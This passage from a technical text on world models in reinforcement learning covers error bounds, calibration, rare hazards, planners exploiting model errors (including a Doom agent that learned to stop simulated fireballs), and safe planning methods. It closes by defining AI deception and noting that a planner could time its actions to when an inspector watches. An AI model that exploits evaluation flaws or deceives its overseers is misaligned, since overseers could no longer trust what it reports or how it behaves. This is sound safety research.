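The proof takes a few lines. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The rewards cancel when we subtract one value from the other:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′)

Here P(s′) and P̂(s′) are the true and predicted chances of reaching *s′* under the policy. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P(s′) V̂(s′) gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′)

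Call the largest value gap in any state D. The first sum is an average of value gaps, so it cannot exceed D. In the second sum, V̂ lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so misplacing a probability of *e* changes the total by at most eR/(1 − γ). Therefore

D ≤ γD + γeR / (1 − γ)

and solving for D gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a wrong step can affect every later reward, and the other because the model can be wrong again at every step.

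With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. At e = 0.01 the bound is 99, so it rules out almost nothing. At e = 0.001 it is 9.9. A shorter horizon tightens the bound considerably. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, it is 0.9 out of a possible 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicted rewards affect the value less, since their effect grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square.

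Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the worst case, because its proof lets the model misplace a fresh *e* of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. The exact worst case is

R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e))

which is 49.7 at e = 0.01 and 9.0 at e = 0.001. They reach it with a simple pair of environments. In one, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a chance *e* at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing ever again. If the second is the real world and the first is the model, the model has left out a small, constant risk of permanent loss. So the worst case is not an exotic one for a safety engineer.

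In the warehouse example, the lemma's condition is much stricter than necessary. Rewards run from −190 to 10, a range of 200. If each trip is one step and γ = 0.99, always taking the long aisle is worth about (8 − 6)/(1 − 0.99) = 200 more than always taking the short one. The lemma guarantees that the model ranks the two policies correctly only if the model's error in each policy's value is less than 100, which requires *e* below about 0.00005. But a model that estimates the risk at 0.011 still ranks them correctly, even though its error is 0.009.

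The lemma shows that long horizons and large possible losses call for much more accurate models. If the bound is small, no fixed policy can be seriously misjudged, but a large bound doesn't show that the model is bad. The lemma also requires the largest error in any state, whereas a test on held-out data usually gives an average.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 2% happen 2% of the time. To test this, engineers sort the predictions into groups by their predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction, p_b, with the observed frequency, f_b. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

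ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |f_b − p_b|

If the warehouse model predicts 0.02 on 10,000 passages of the doorway, a person should step out on about 200 of them.

A calibrated model can still lack important information. For example, the lamp is lit on one trip in ten, when someone is behind the door. A model that always predicts 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but one that correctly predicts 0.2 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise is far more useful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes them. Lower scores are better, and the model that ignores the lamp scores 0.0196, while the other scores 0.016.

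For numerical predictions, engineers check coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside the predicted range. If errors follow a bell curve, 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, and 95% within two.

Many systems get their ranges from an ensemble, a group of predictors trained on the same task. Where data are plentiful the predictors tend to agree, so their disagreement can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), use it to find the region within which a world model's predictions are reliable, which they call the knowledge boundary. With K predictors f₁ to f_K and their average f̄, the disagreement is

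u(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Singh tested the disagreement among members of a published five-member ensemble for the four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, it ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error (1 would be a perfect match). But the predicted ranges were much too narrow. One standard deviation should cover 68% of true values, but it covered 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

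Singh traces part of this to the design. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also gives them all the same average prediction at each step, which stops their rollouts from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33%. Rescaling the ranges separately for each rollout length brought coverage at one standard deviation close to the target. Coverage at two standard deviations was still only 84% over 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than in a bell curve.

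Whether this matters depends on how the robot uses the number. If its planner only avoids the more uncertain of two routes, the number just has to rank them correctly. Under a rule such as "enter the aisle only if the risk is below 0.01", the size of the number must also be right. For rare accidents, that includes the extreme values, which the rescaling did not fix.

### Rare hazards

Wang and colleagues warn that an overall calibration score can hide severe overconfidence about rare hazards. The same is true of every average in this section. The remedy is to label the hazardous steps, H, and to compute the error on them alone:

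E_H = (1/N_H) Σ errorᵢ, summed over the steps *i* in H

If the model estimates the risk at the doorway at 0.005 instead of 0.02, the estimated value of a trip down the short aisle is 10 − 0.005 × 200 = 9 instead of 6. The robot then chooses the short aisle over the long one, which is worth 8. The choice changes at an estimated risk of p = 0.01, where 10 − 200p = 8.

The doorway error barely changes the model's average error. If doorway steps make up 1% of the data and the model is perfect everywhere else, its average total-variation error is 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.00015. Its negative log-likelihood is worse by 0.013 nats on a doorway step, but by only 0.00013 nats on average. A model that is right about the doorway but has an error of 0.01 on all other steps, say about how boxes shift on the robot's tray, has an average error more than sixty times as large, yet a robot planning with it would still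 choose the right aisle.

Separate tests on hazards need to include enough hazardous events for the results to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the raw number of events and the number of opportunities for them, since a small sample with no accidents doesn't mean that the accident rate is zero. They also suggest reporting results separately for contact, near-collisions and encounters with other agents, and for each rollout length that the planner uses.

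### Situations that a new policy will bring about

Held-out data usually come from the same policy as the training data, so both are sparse in the same places. If a new policy raises the share of doorway steps from 1% to 20%, the average error rises from 0.00015 to 0.003, even though the model and the warehouse are unchanged.

Some versions of the simulation lemma count only the model's errors in places that the policy reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the value gap as a discounted sum of the one-step errors along the policy's path through the real environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states that the policy visits inside the model, which engineers can sample without running the policy in the real environment.

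Engineers can estimate the new average from old data by giving each recorded step a weight:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The first ratio compares how often the two policies reach the state, and the second compares how often they take the action in that state. The weighted average error is Σ wᵢ errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used the same weights to correct uncertainty estimates. They worked with a released world model that predicts image features, and with 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm. Their method, conformal prediction, finds the size that 90% of the model's errors on a calibration set stay below, and uses it as the radius of a region around each new prediction. The region should contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

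One experiment imitated a change of policy by resampling the recorded steps so that large movements became more common. Under the strongest change, the 90% regions contained only 55.0% of outcomes. Weighting the calibration errors brought coverage back to 91.0%. Coverage was 90.9% when the weights were estimated by a classifier trained to tell old situations from new ones. The classifier needs the new policy's states and actions but not their outcomes. Weighting reduced the effective sample from 500 calibration steps to 73. Capping the weights at five keeps more of the sample, but it lowered coverage to 83.8%.

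Reweighting the old data cannot make up for situations missing from it. Coverage of 90% is an average over everything the new policy does, so the uncovered 10% could all be at the doorway.

Delgrange and colleagues limit how much each update can change the policy. They prove that if the new policy stays close to the old one, its real improvement is at least its improvement in the model minus a term proportional to the model's loss on the old policy's data. Close means that the ratio of new to old probability lies between 2 − 1/γ and 1/γ for every action, so at γ = 0.99 each probability can change by only about 1% of its old value. An update that switches a robot from one aisle to the other far exceeds this limit.

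### Decision-critical error

The mistake at the doorway is small by most measures, but it changes what the robot does. Wang and colleagues define a decision-critical error as one that changes at least one safety-relevant relation among the available plans. Examples are which plan ranks as safest, whether a plan counts as feasible, how much risk it appears to carry, and which action the robot takes. If G(M, z, A) lists these relations for model M, latent state *z* and plans A, then

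DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

where one of the two models serves as the reference.

The size of an error doesn't determine whether it is decision-critical. If the model estimated the doorway risk at 0.05, it would be off by 0.03, twice as much as before, but it would value the short aisle at 0 and the robot would correctly take the long one. Whether an error is decision-critical also depends on the alternatives. If the long aisle paid 9.5, the estimate of 0.005 would no longer change the choice, because it would put the short aisle's value at only 9. So the same model can be accurate enough for one warehouse and dangerous in another with the same doorway.

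The true transition probabilities are not available, so the model must be tested against another reference. Wang and colleagues propose a paired-candidate protocol, as a recommendation rather than an established standard. Engineers evaluate a fixed set of plans from one starting situation, both in the model and in a reference, which is an independent simulator or a controlled test area. They then compute the selection regret, U(τ*) − U(τ̂), where U is a plan's value in the reference, τ* is the best feasible plan and τ̂ is the plan the model scores highest. In the warehouse example, the regret is 8 − 6 = 2 per trip. Engineers should also count the dangerous plans that the model classes as safe separately from the safe plans that it classes as dangerous, because only the first kind of error leads to accidents.

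A fixed set of plans may not contain the safe plan, and a planner that searches freely tends to find the plans that the model overrates.

### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues sort the evidence about a world model's safety into four levels:

- **Model:** whether the predictions and their uncertainties are right. For example, the predicted risk at the doorway matches the observed rate.
- **Planning:** whether the model leads a planner to the right choices. For example, the planner ranks the long aisle above the short one.
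- **Behaviour:** what happens when the robot acts. Engineers count collisions, near misses, emergency stops and completed deliveries.
- **Operation:** whether the system stays safe over months of use. Engineers measure, for example, how soon a monitor notices that more people are using the door, and whether a software update brings back an old fault.

Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. A robot with a perfect model can still hit someone if its brakes respond late. A month without accidents also doesn't show that a robot's model is accurate, since a locked door may have kept it away from people. Wang and colleagues found no single evaluation resource that covers the chain from the model's internal state to physical harm, timely intervention and repeated updates.

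The work on knowledge boundaries shows that improvement at one level doesn't guarantee improvement at another. Liu and colleagues reward the agent for exploring where the ensemble disagrees, and discard rollouts in which too many states are unusually uncertain. In simulated highway driving, their agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, but its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. It drove 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, so if crash intensity adds up over a drive, the two agents had about the same crash intensity per metre. Filtering out unreliable predictions improved the driving score without making the driving clearly safer.

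### Does better prediction give better control?

Developers train a world model to predict well but use it to earn reward, a basic difficulty that Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared prediction with reward for 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear relation. They then altered only the last layer of one cart model, searching for changes that lowered the reward without hurting the predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly, so a prediction score alone could not have revealed the damage.

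Later work doesn't support the conclusion that accuracy is unimportant. *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Babaeizadeh and Erhan, 2021) found a strong correlation between accurate image prediction and an agent's performance. The correlation with accurate reward prediction was weaker, and a better reward predictor sometimes made the agent worse. When all agents learned from the same fixed data, models that fitted it better usually gave better results. These models were not always the best for agents that explored for themselves, because exploration changes the data.

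In *Should Models Be Accurate?*, Saleh (2023) trained models only to be useful for learning, without requiring their predictions to resemble the world. In a small maze with changing rewards, these models matched or beat an accurate model. Such a model would be a poor basis for a safety case, because an inspector could not check its predictions against anything.

The horizon explains some of the disagreement. In the two-room task, Singh compared three versions of LeWorldModel whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. With goals 25 steps away, the more accurate versions did better, reaching 94%, 84% and 78% of goals, from most to least accurate. With goals 100 steps away and a longer time limit, they reached 26%, 14% and 80%, in the same order. The two most accurate versions ended further from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random. This was one simple task with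 one training run per version, so the reversal, though large, may not be general.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, looked at which part of the error affects a choice. Suppose a model predicts outcomes p₁ to p_K for K plans from the same start, and the real outcomes are z₁ to z_K, with averages p̄ and z̄. The mean squared error splits exactly in two:

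(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first part is an error that all plans share, such as predicting that every trip takes ten seconds longer than it does. The second is the error in the predicted differences between plans, which would include the mistake about the doorway.

The study tested four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting situations per task and 300 plans per start. The error shared across plans was larger than the error that differed between them in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differing error led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, although it left more total error. A separate experiment on LeWorldModel gave the opposite result on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which error to fix first. Both corrections use the real outcomes, which a robot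 doesn't have in advance. Training models to reduce the differing error improved some predictions, but 72 training runs did not confirm any gain in completed tasks over ordinary training.

Min and colleagues also report that a model's latent states collapsed without the loss term that prevents this. The prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the agent's success rate also fell on every task. Engineers therefore can't compare latent prediction errors between models with different encoders.

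Tests that are closer to the planner's job seem to predict success better. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) computes a "plannable range" for each task without running the agent. For eight new tasks, it predicted at least 95% success if the range was above zero and at most 30% if it was zero, and seven of the predictions were correct. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), there is still no benchmark that runs a robot with a world model and a matched robot without one on the same tasks, and reports the difference for each ability. Without that comparison, a high prediction score doesn't show that the predictions make a robot act better.

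## Planning with the model without exploiting its errors

A planner compares the predicted results of many plans and carries out the one that scores best. That plan may score best because it is good or because the model overrated it, and the prediction alone doesn't show which.

### From predictions to actions

In model-predictive control, the agent makes a new plan before every action. A common version searches with the cross-entropy method:

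1. The agent computes the latent state from its latest observation.
2. It draws many random sequences of H actions, where H is the planning horizon.
3. The model predicts a rollout for each sequence, and the agent scores it.
4. The agent keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and scores those too. It repeats this a few times.
5. It takes the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest and goes back to step 1.

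The score of a sequence is usually

J = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴV̂(ẑ_H)

where the last term estimates the value of everything after the horizon. Planning again after each step means that a fresh observation soon replaces a wrong prediction. However, it can't undo an action. Once the warehouse robot is in the short aisle and a person steps out, no new plan will stop it in time.

Tree search suits problems with a limited number of distinct actions, such as board games. MuZero builds a tree whose branches are actions. It follows branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and at the end of the path the model predicts one new state and its value. MuZero then updates the estimates along the path. After many repetitions, it picks its move according to how often the search followed each first branch.

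An agent that trains a policy on rollouts, as the Dreamer agents do, also searches for good actions inside the model. It searches during training and stores the results in the policy.

### How far ahead an agent can plan

A more accurate model can support longer plans. By Lobel and Parr's proven limit, a model with a total-variation error of 0.01 per step is guaranteed to share at least half its probability with the real world for only about 69 steps. With an error of 0.001, the guarantee extends to about 693 steps. But longer plans are harder to search. With four possible actions per step, there are about a million ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans.

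Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, deal with both problems by splitting the plan into stages. In their system, ID-WM, a high-level model proposes states that the agent could reach within 25 steps, without specifying the actions. The planner chains five such states into a route towards the goal. A low-level world model then searches for the actions that lead from each state to the next.

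In the test, ID-WM had to push a T-shaped block into a target position using camera images. Its low-level model was DINO-WM, an existing world model that was also tested by itself. HWM is another two-level system. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
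| HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

Since ID-WM and DINO-WM predict single steps with the same model, better one-step accuracy can't explain the difference at 75 steps. The low-level model was already accurate enough for 25 steps, and the hierarchy let the agent combine several stretches of that length. The hierarchy made the search slower, though, and half the attempts at 75 steps still failed.

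*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) gives another example of good local accuracy with poor planning. The researchers trained a network to infer which action connects two neighbouring latent states, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.993, where 1 is perfect). They then planned along a straight line in latent space from the start to the goal. The plans were poor because the points on such a line are not necessarily states that the agent can pass through.

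How quickly success falls as goals get more distant depends on the task. The planner in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) was about as successful with distant goals as with near ones when moving between two rooms or handling cubes, but not when pushing the T-shaped block. Planning further ahead than the model was built for can also reduce success. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026), a simulated robot trained with three-step plans threaded a nut in 89.2% of 640 attempts with three-step plans, 70.2% with eight-step plans and 50.6% with fifteen-step plans.

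### Why more search finds more error

Model exploitation occurs when a planner selects actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This doesn't require intent, since choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates is enough to cause it. Tampering with a reward sensor is a different problem, because the agent's model may be correct.

Suppose that *n* plans are equally good and that the model's estimate of each one has an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the highest estimate. On average, it overrates the chosen plan by

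m(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the probability of an error below *x*. The second column of the table gives this average. The third column is for a different case, in which the model badly overrates one plan in a thousand, and gives the chance that the search comes across at least one of them.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-thousand error |
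|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.99% |

More search therefore finds more error, even though the model is equally accurate in every row, but this doesn't always make the choice worse. If the plans' true values have a standard deviation of τ and the model's errors have a standard deviation of σ, error accounts for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the chosen plan's apparent lead over the average plan. With σ = τ = 1, half the lead is real. The real part is 1.1 for the best-looking of 10 plans and 2.3 for the best-looking of 1,000, so the larger search finds a better plan but also overrates it more.

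The third column is more worrying for safety. Suppose one plan in a thousand takes the robot through a gap between shelves where it has never driven, and the model wrongly predicts a clear shortcut there. A planner that compares ten plans will probably never consider such a plan, but one that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. The cross-entropy method makes this worse because, after finding one such plan, it draws more like it. Zhou and colleagues call these false shortcuts "wormholes".

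According to Wang and colleagues, the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. Average accuracy on held-out data is therefore a poor measure of a planner's safety.

### The agent that stopped monsters from firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, reported an early and clear case. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

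The world model learned from recordings of a player that moved at random. It predicted the next compressed image and whether the player would die. A small controller was then trained entirely inside the model. In each generation, the best of 64 candidates were kept and varied to produce the next generation.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters in the model from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it disappear by moving in a certain way. This does not work in the real game. The controller could find these movements partly because it received the model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Any policy that acts on a latent state has similar access when it trains inside the model.

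Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how random its sampled futures are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
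| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't need a trick to score well and couldn't learn to dodge.

More randomness made tricks harder to find, but it also made the game harder to learn. The best average came at 1.15. A safety engineer might still prefer 1.30, where results varied much less: one standard deviation below the average is 614 steps at 1.30 and 536 at 1.15. Scores in the model were no use for making this choice, because the worst controllers scored highest there. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game. That does no harm in Doom, but in the warehouse the same test would mean driving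 past the doorway under each of five policies.

### Values of states that don't exist

An agent can also go wrong without searching for long plans. Dyna-style agents update their value estimates with single steps that the model predicts. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, point out that the model may predict a state that can't occur. The agent then updates a real state towards the value of the impossible one:

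Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the size of the update and ŝ′ is the predicted state. The value of ŝ′ is arbitrary because it depends on how the developer set the initial values and how the network generalises. The study's hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states harms policy learning.

Its example is BorderWorld, a grid with a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west shifts the agent one square almost everywhere, so a neural network tends to predict the same shift next to the border, which would put the agent inside it. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that reaching the goal earns 1, and that every state starts with a value of 1. The move into the border then looks worth 0.9. If the goal is ten moves away, the first move towards it is worth only 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so the agent heads for the border. It never gets inside,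 so it can't correct the border square's value from experience. In a world this simple, the agent may eventually correct the model instead, but the study found that the problem persisted in several standard test environments.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared four kinds of update, in which the model predicts either forwards to the next state or backwards to a possible previous state, and the update covers either one step or several. If the model predicts backwards from a real state and the update covers the whole path, every target is the value of a real state. An invented state may still receive a value, but that value isn't used to update any real state. In BorderWorld, this combination worked with an imperfect model, while the other three failed. However, what came before a state depends on the policy as well as on the world, so the backward model becomes out of date if the robot changes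 how it approaches the aisle. The study avoided part of this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy.

### Shorter rollouts

If errors grow along a rollout, the agent can keep its rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that does this, called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO draws a real situation from the replay buffer, predicts *k* steps from there under the current policy, and trains the policy on those predicted steps. It uses many short rollouts from different points instead of a few long ones from the start, so training still covers the whole task.

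Their analysis also shows when one more step is worth predicting. Let ε_π be the largest total-variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Let ε′ be the model's error in the situations that the current policy reaches, and let r_max be the largest possible reward. After collecting terms, their bound is

real return ≥ predicted return − [2r_max/(1 − γ)] × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε′]

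The first term in the last bracket falls as *k* grows, because the result depends less on the old policy. The second term rises, because model errors build up. Going from *k* to *k* + 1 steps lowers the first term by γᵏε_π and raises the second by ε′, so another step pays as long as

ε′ < γᵏε_π

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model error ε′ is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If ε′ is above 0.1, the agent shouldn't use the model at all.

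An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error grows by twice the change in policy. Under that assumption, adding another model step never improves the bound. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more data. This measurement is the justification for using the model, and engineers would have to repeat it for each new system.

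MBPO learned from fewer real samples than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. However, a short rollout covers only *k* steps. A collision at step *k* + 1 affects the policy only if the value function already reflects it, and the value function may have learned from the same collision-free data.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Another remedy is to lower the score of plans that the model knows little about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed such a method for agents that learn only from recorded data, where no new experience will correct the model. The agent trains on a penalised reward:

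r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where *u* is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If *u* is at least as large as the true error everywhere and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. A plan could then no longer look better than it is.

The reasoning behind the simulation lemma shows that λ = γR/(1 − γ) is large enough if rewards span a range of R and *u* is at least as large as the total-variation error. In the warehouse, with R = 200 and γ = 0.99, λ would be 19,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then subtract 19.8 from the reward for each trip, which is more than either aisle earns. Engineers can use a much smaller λ and tune it by hand, but then they lose the guarantee. They also don't know the true error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it with heuristics, such as the variance that the model predicts.

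The penalty can make an agent too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain expert behaviour. A related method, MOReL, ends a rollout as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO is more flexible because it lets the agent pass briefly through an uncertain region if the reward beyond is high enough, but that flexibility isn't clearly an advantage for a robot near people.

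According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *u* usually measures the disagreement within an ensemble. But predictors that learned from the same data can agree and all be wrong. If five predictors learn from the same forty collision-free trips, they may all predict a clear aisle, and the penalty will be close to zero where the robot needs it. The scale of *u* also matters, because the agent subtracts λ*u* from a reward. The ensemble that Singh tested understated its errors by different amounts at different rollout lengths, and no single λ would correct that.

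The highway-driving agent of Liu and colleagues uses uncertainty to filter rollouts. Uncertainty normally rises with depth, so a fixed threshold would reject late steps just for being late. They keep a running average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for each depth *t*, and flag a state if

uₜ > μₜ + 2σₜ

The agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states carry a flag. In driving tests, this worked better than pooling the statistics over all depths. Across six simulated control tasks, the full method averaged 607.9 points and DreamerV3 averaged 456.5. On the task that involves spinning an object quickly and precisely, a model-free agent scored 846.7 points and the full method scored 756.9.

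However, the filter rejects only rollouts that are unusually uncertain for the current model, so if the model is poor everywhere, the threshold rises too. This may partly explain why filtering didn't make the driving clearly safer. The agent's bonus for exploring uncertain states is a sensible way to improve the model in a simulator, but in the warehouse it would send the robot to the doorway because the model is uncertain about who will come through.

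### Limits on predicted harm

So far, a collision has been a large negative reward, so a high enough payment for the trip can outweigh it. If the short aisle paid 15 instead of 10, it would be worth 15 − 0.02 × 200 = 11, and even a robot with a perfect model would choose it over the long aisle's 8. To prevent this, engineers can count harm separately, as a cost, and set a limit *d* on it. The planner then picks the plan with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is below the limit:

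maximise J(plan), subject to J_c(plan) < d

SafeDreamer, which extends the Dreamer agents, plans this way, using a version of the cross-entropy method that keeps only sequences within the limit. It also trains a policy under the same kind of constraint. With a limit of one collision per thousand trips and an accurate model, the robot would take the long aisle however large the reward for taking the short one.

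The limit applies to predicted harm, so the planner can exploit errors in the cost model too. Suppose the actual harm from each of 1,000 plans exceeds the limit by two standard deviations of the model's error. About 23 will still appear to be within the limit. If they are faster than the safe plans, the planner will choose one of them.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that the limit on predicted costs is hard to set. If the agent adds up predicted costs over only three steps and allows a total of 1, it can commit about 70 violations in 200 steps without exceeding the limit. If it also counts estimated costs beyond its planning horizon, a low limit stops it from exploring and it learns almost nothing, while a higher limit sharply increases violations.

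A constraint is more reliable when it doesn't depend on a long prediction. The nut-threading robot had to keep its contact force below 5 newtons, and a formula adjusted each action to stay within that limit. The robot succeeded less often with longer plans, but *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* reports that it never broke the limit in 3,840 additional attempts at three tasks using those plans. Most hazards are harder to express than a maximum force. The warehouse robot, for example, has no similar formula for determining whether someone is behind the door.

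### Switching between planning and a policy

Latyshev and colleagues' own agent, SPOWL, uses the policy as a standard for the planner. It plans only three steps ahead. First, it predicts several rollouts under its safety-trained policy and computes their average return and average cost. It then keeps only plans with at least that return and at most that cost. The limit therefore adapts as the policy improves. Before acting, the agent makes a second comparison, this time between the planned action and the policy's action:

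- If Q̂(plan) ≥ Q̂(policy) and Q̂_c(plan) ≤ Q̂_c(policy), it takes the planned action.
- Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.

Here Q̂ is the estimated future reward and Q̂_c is the estimated future cost. In the experiments, more than 60% of actions came from planning. Planning alone did well with a simple robot and on object-pushing tasks, while the policy alone learned faster with a four-legged robot, which was harder to control.

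The study compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, on simulated robots that must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. Each agent trained for 5 million steps. In the table, the first number is the reward per episode and the second is the safety cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
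| Simple robot, reach goals, harder version | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |

On the first task, SPOWL removed nearly all the cost with almost no loss of reward. On the harder version, acting safely halved its reward, and some cost remained. SafeDreamer was safer on three of the four tasks, but mostly because it did very little. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, because the agents received lists of sensor readings, while its best published results come from tasks with images.

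The experiments also show that safety depends heavily on how an agent combines uncertain estimates. SPOWL has five estimates of future cost. When Latyshev and colleagues trained it on the lowest, the agent underestimated danger and committed many violations. Using the highest led to overestimates and worse solutions, so they used the average.

Switching protects the agent only if the policy chooses well in the situations where the planner makes mistakes. The study describes the policy as unaffected by uncertainty in the model's predictions, but the policy is trained partly on latent states that the model predicts, and the agent scores both actions with the same value estimates. If the latent state doesn't record the lamp at the warehouse door, neither the planner nor the policy can take it into account.

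SPOWL also has to learn what is dangerous by encountering it. Early in training, it had seen few unsafe events, and its short-range cost predictions were too optimistic. On the first task in the table, its cost averaged 0.0133 per step over all of training, or roughly 66,500 in total. The finished agent's cost of 1.5 per episode doesn't include the cost during training.

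## Judging whether the model makes deception possible

The dangerous plans discussed so far came from wrong predictions. A planner can also do harm with correct ones, for example by working out when an inspector will be watching. To judge whether a world model makes deception possible, engineers need a definition of deception and a list of the predictions that deception requires.

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing another agent to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate this as three conditions that a program can check. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

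- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T has a false belief about φ
- S does not believe φ

Belief and intention can be defined by behaviour, without deciding whether a machine has a mind. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If it would, it intended the outcome.

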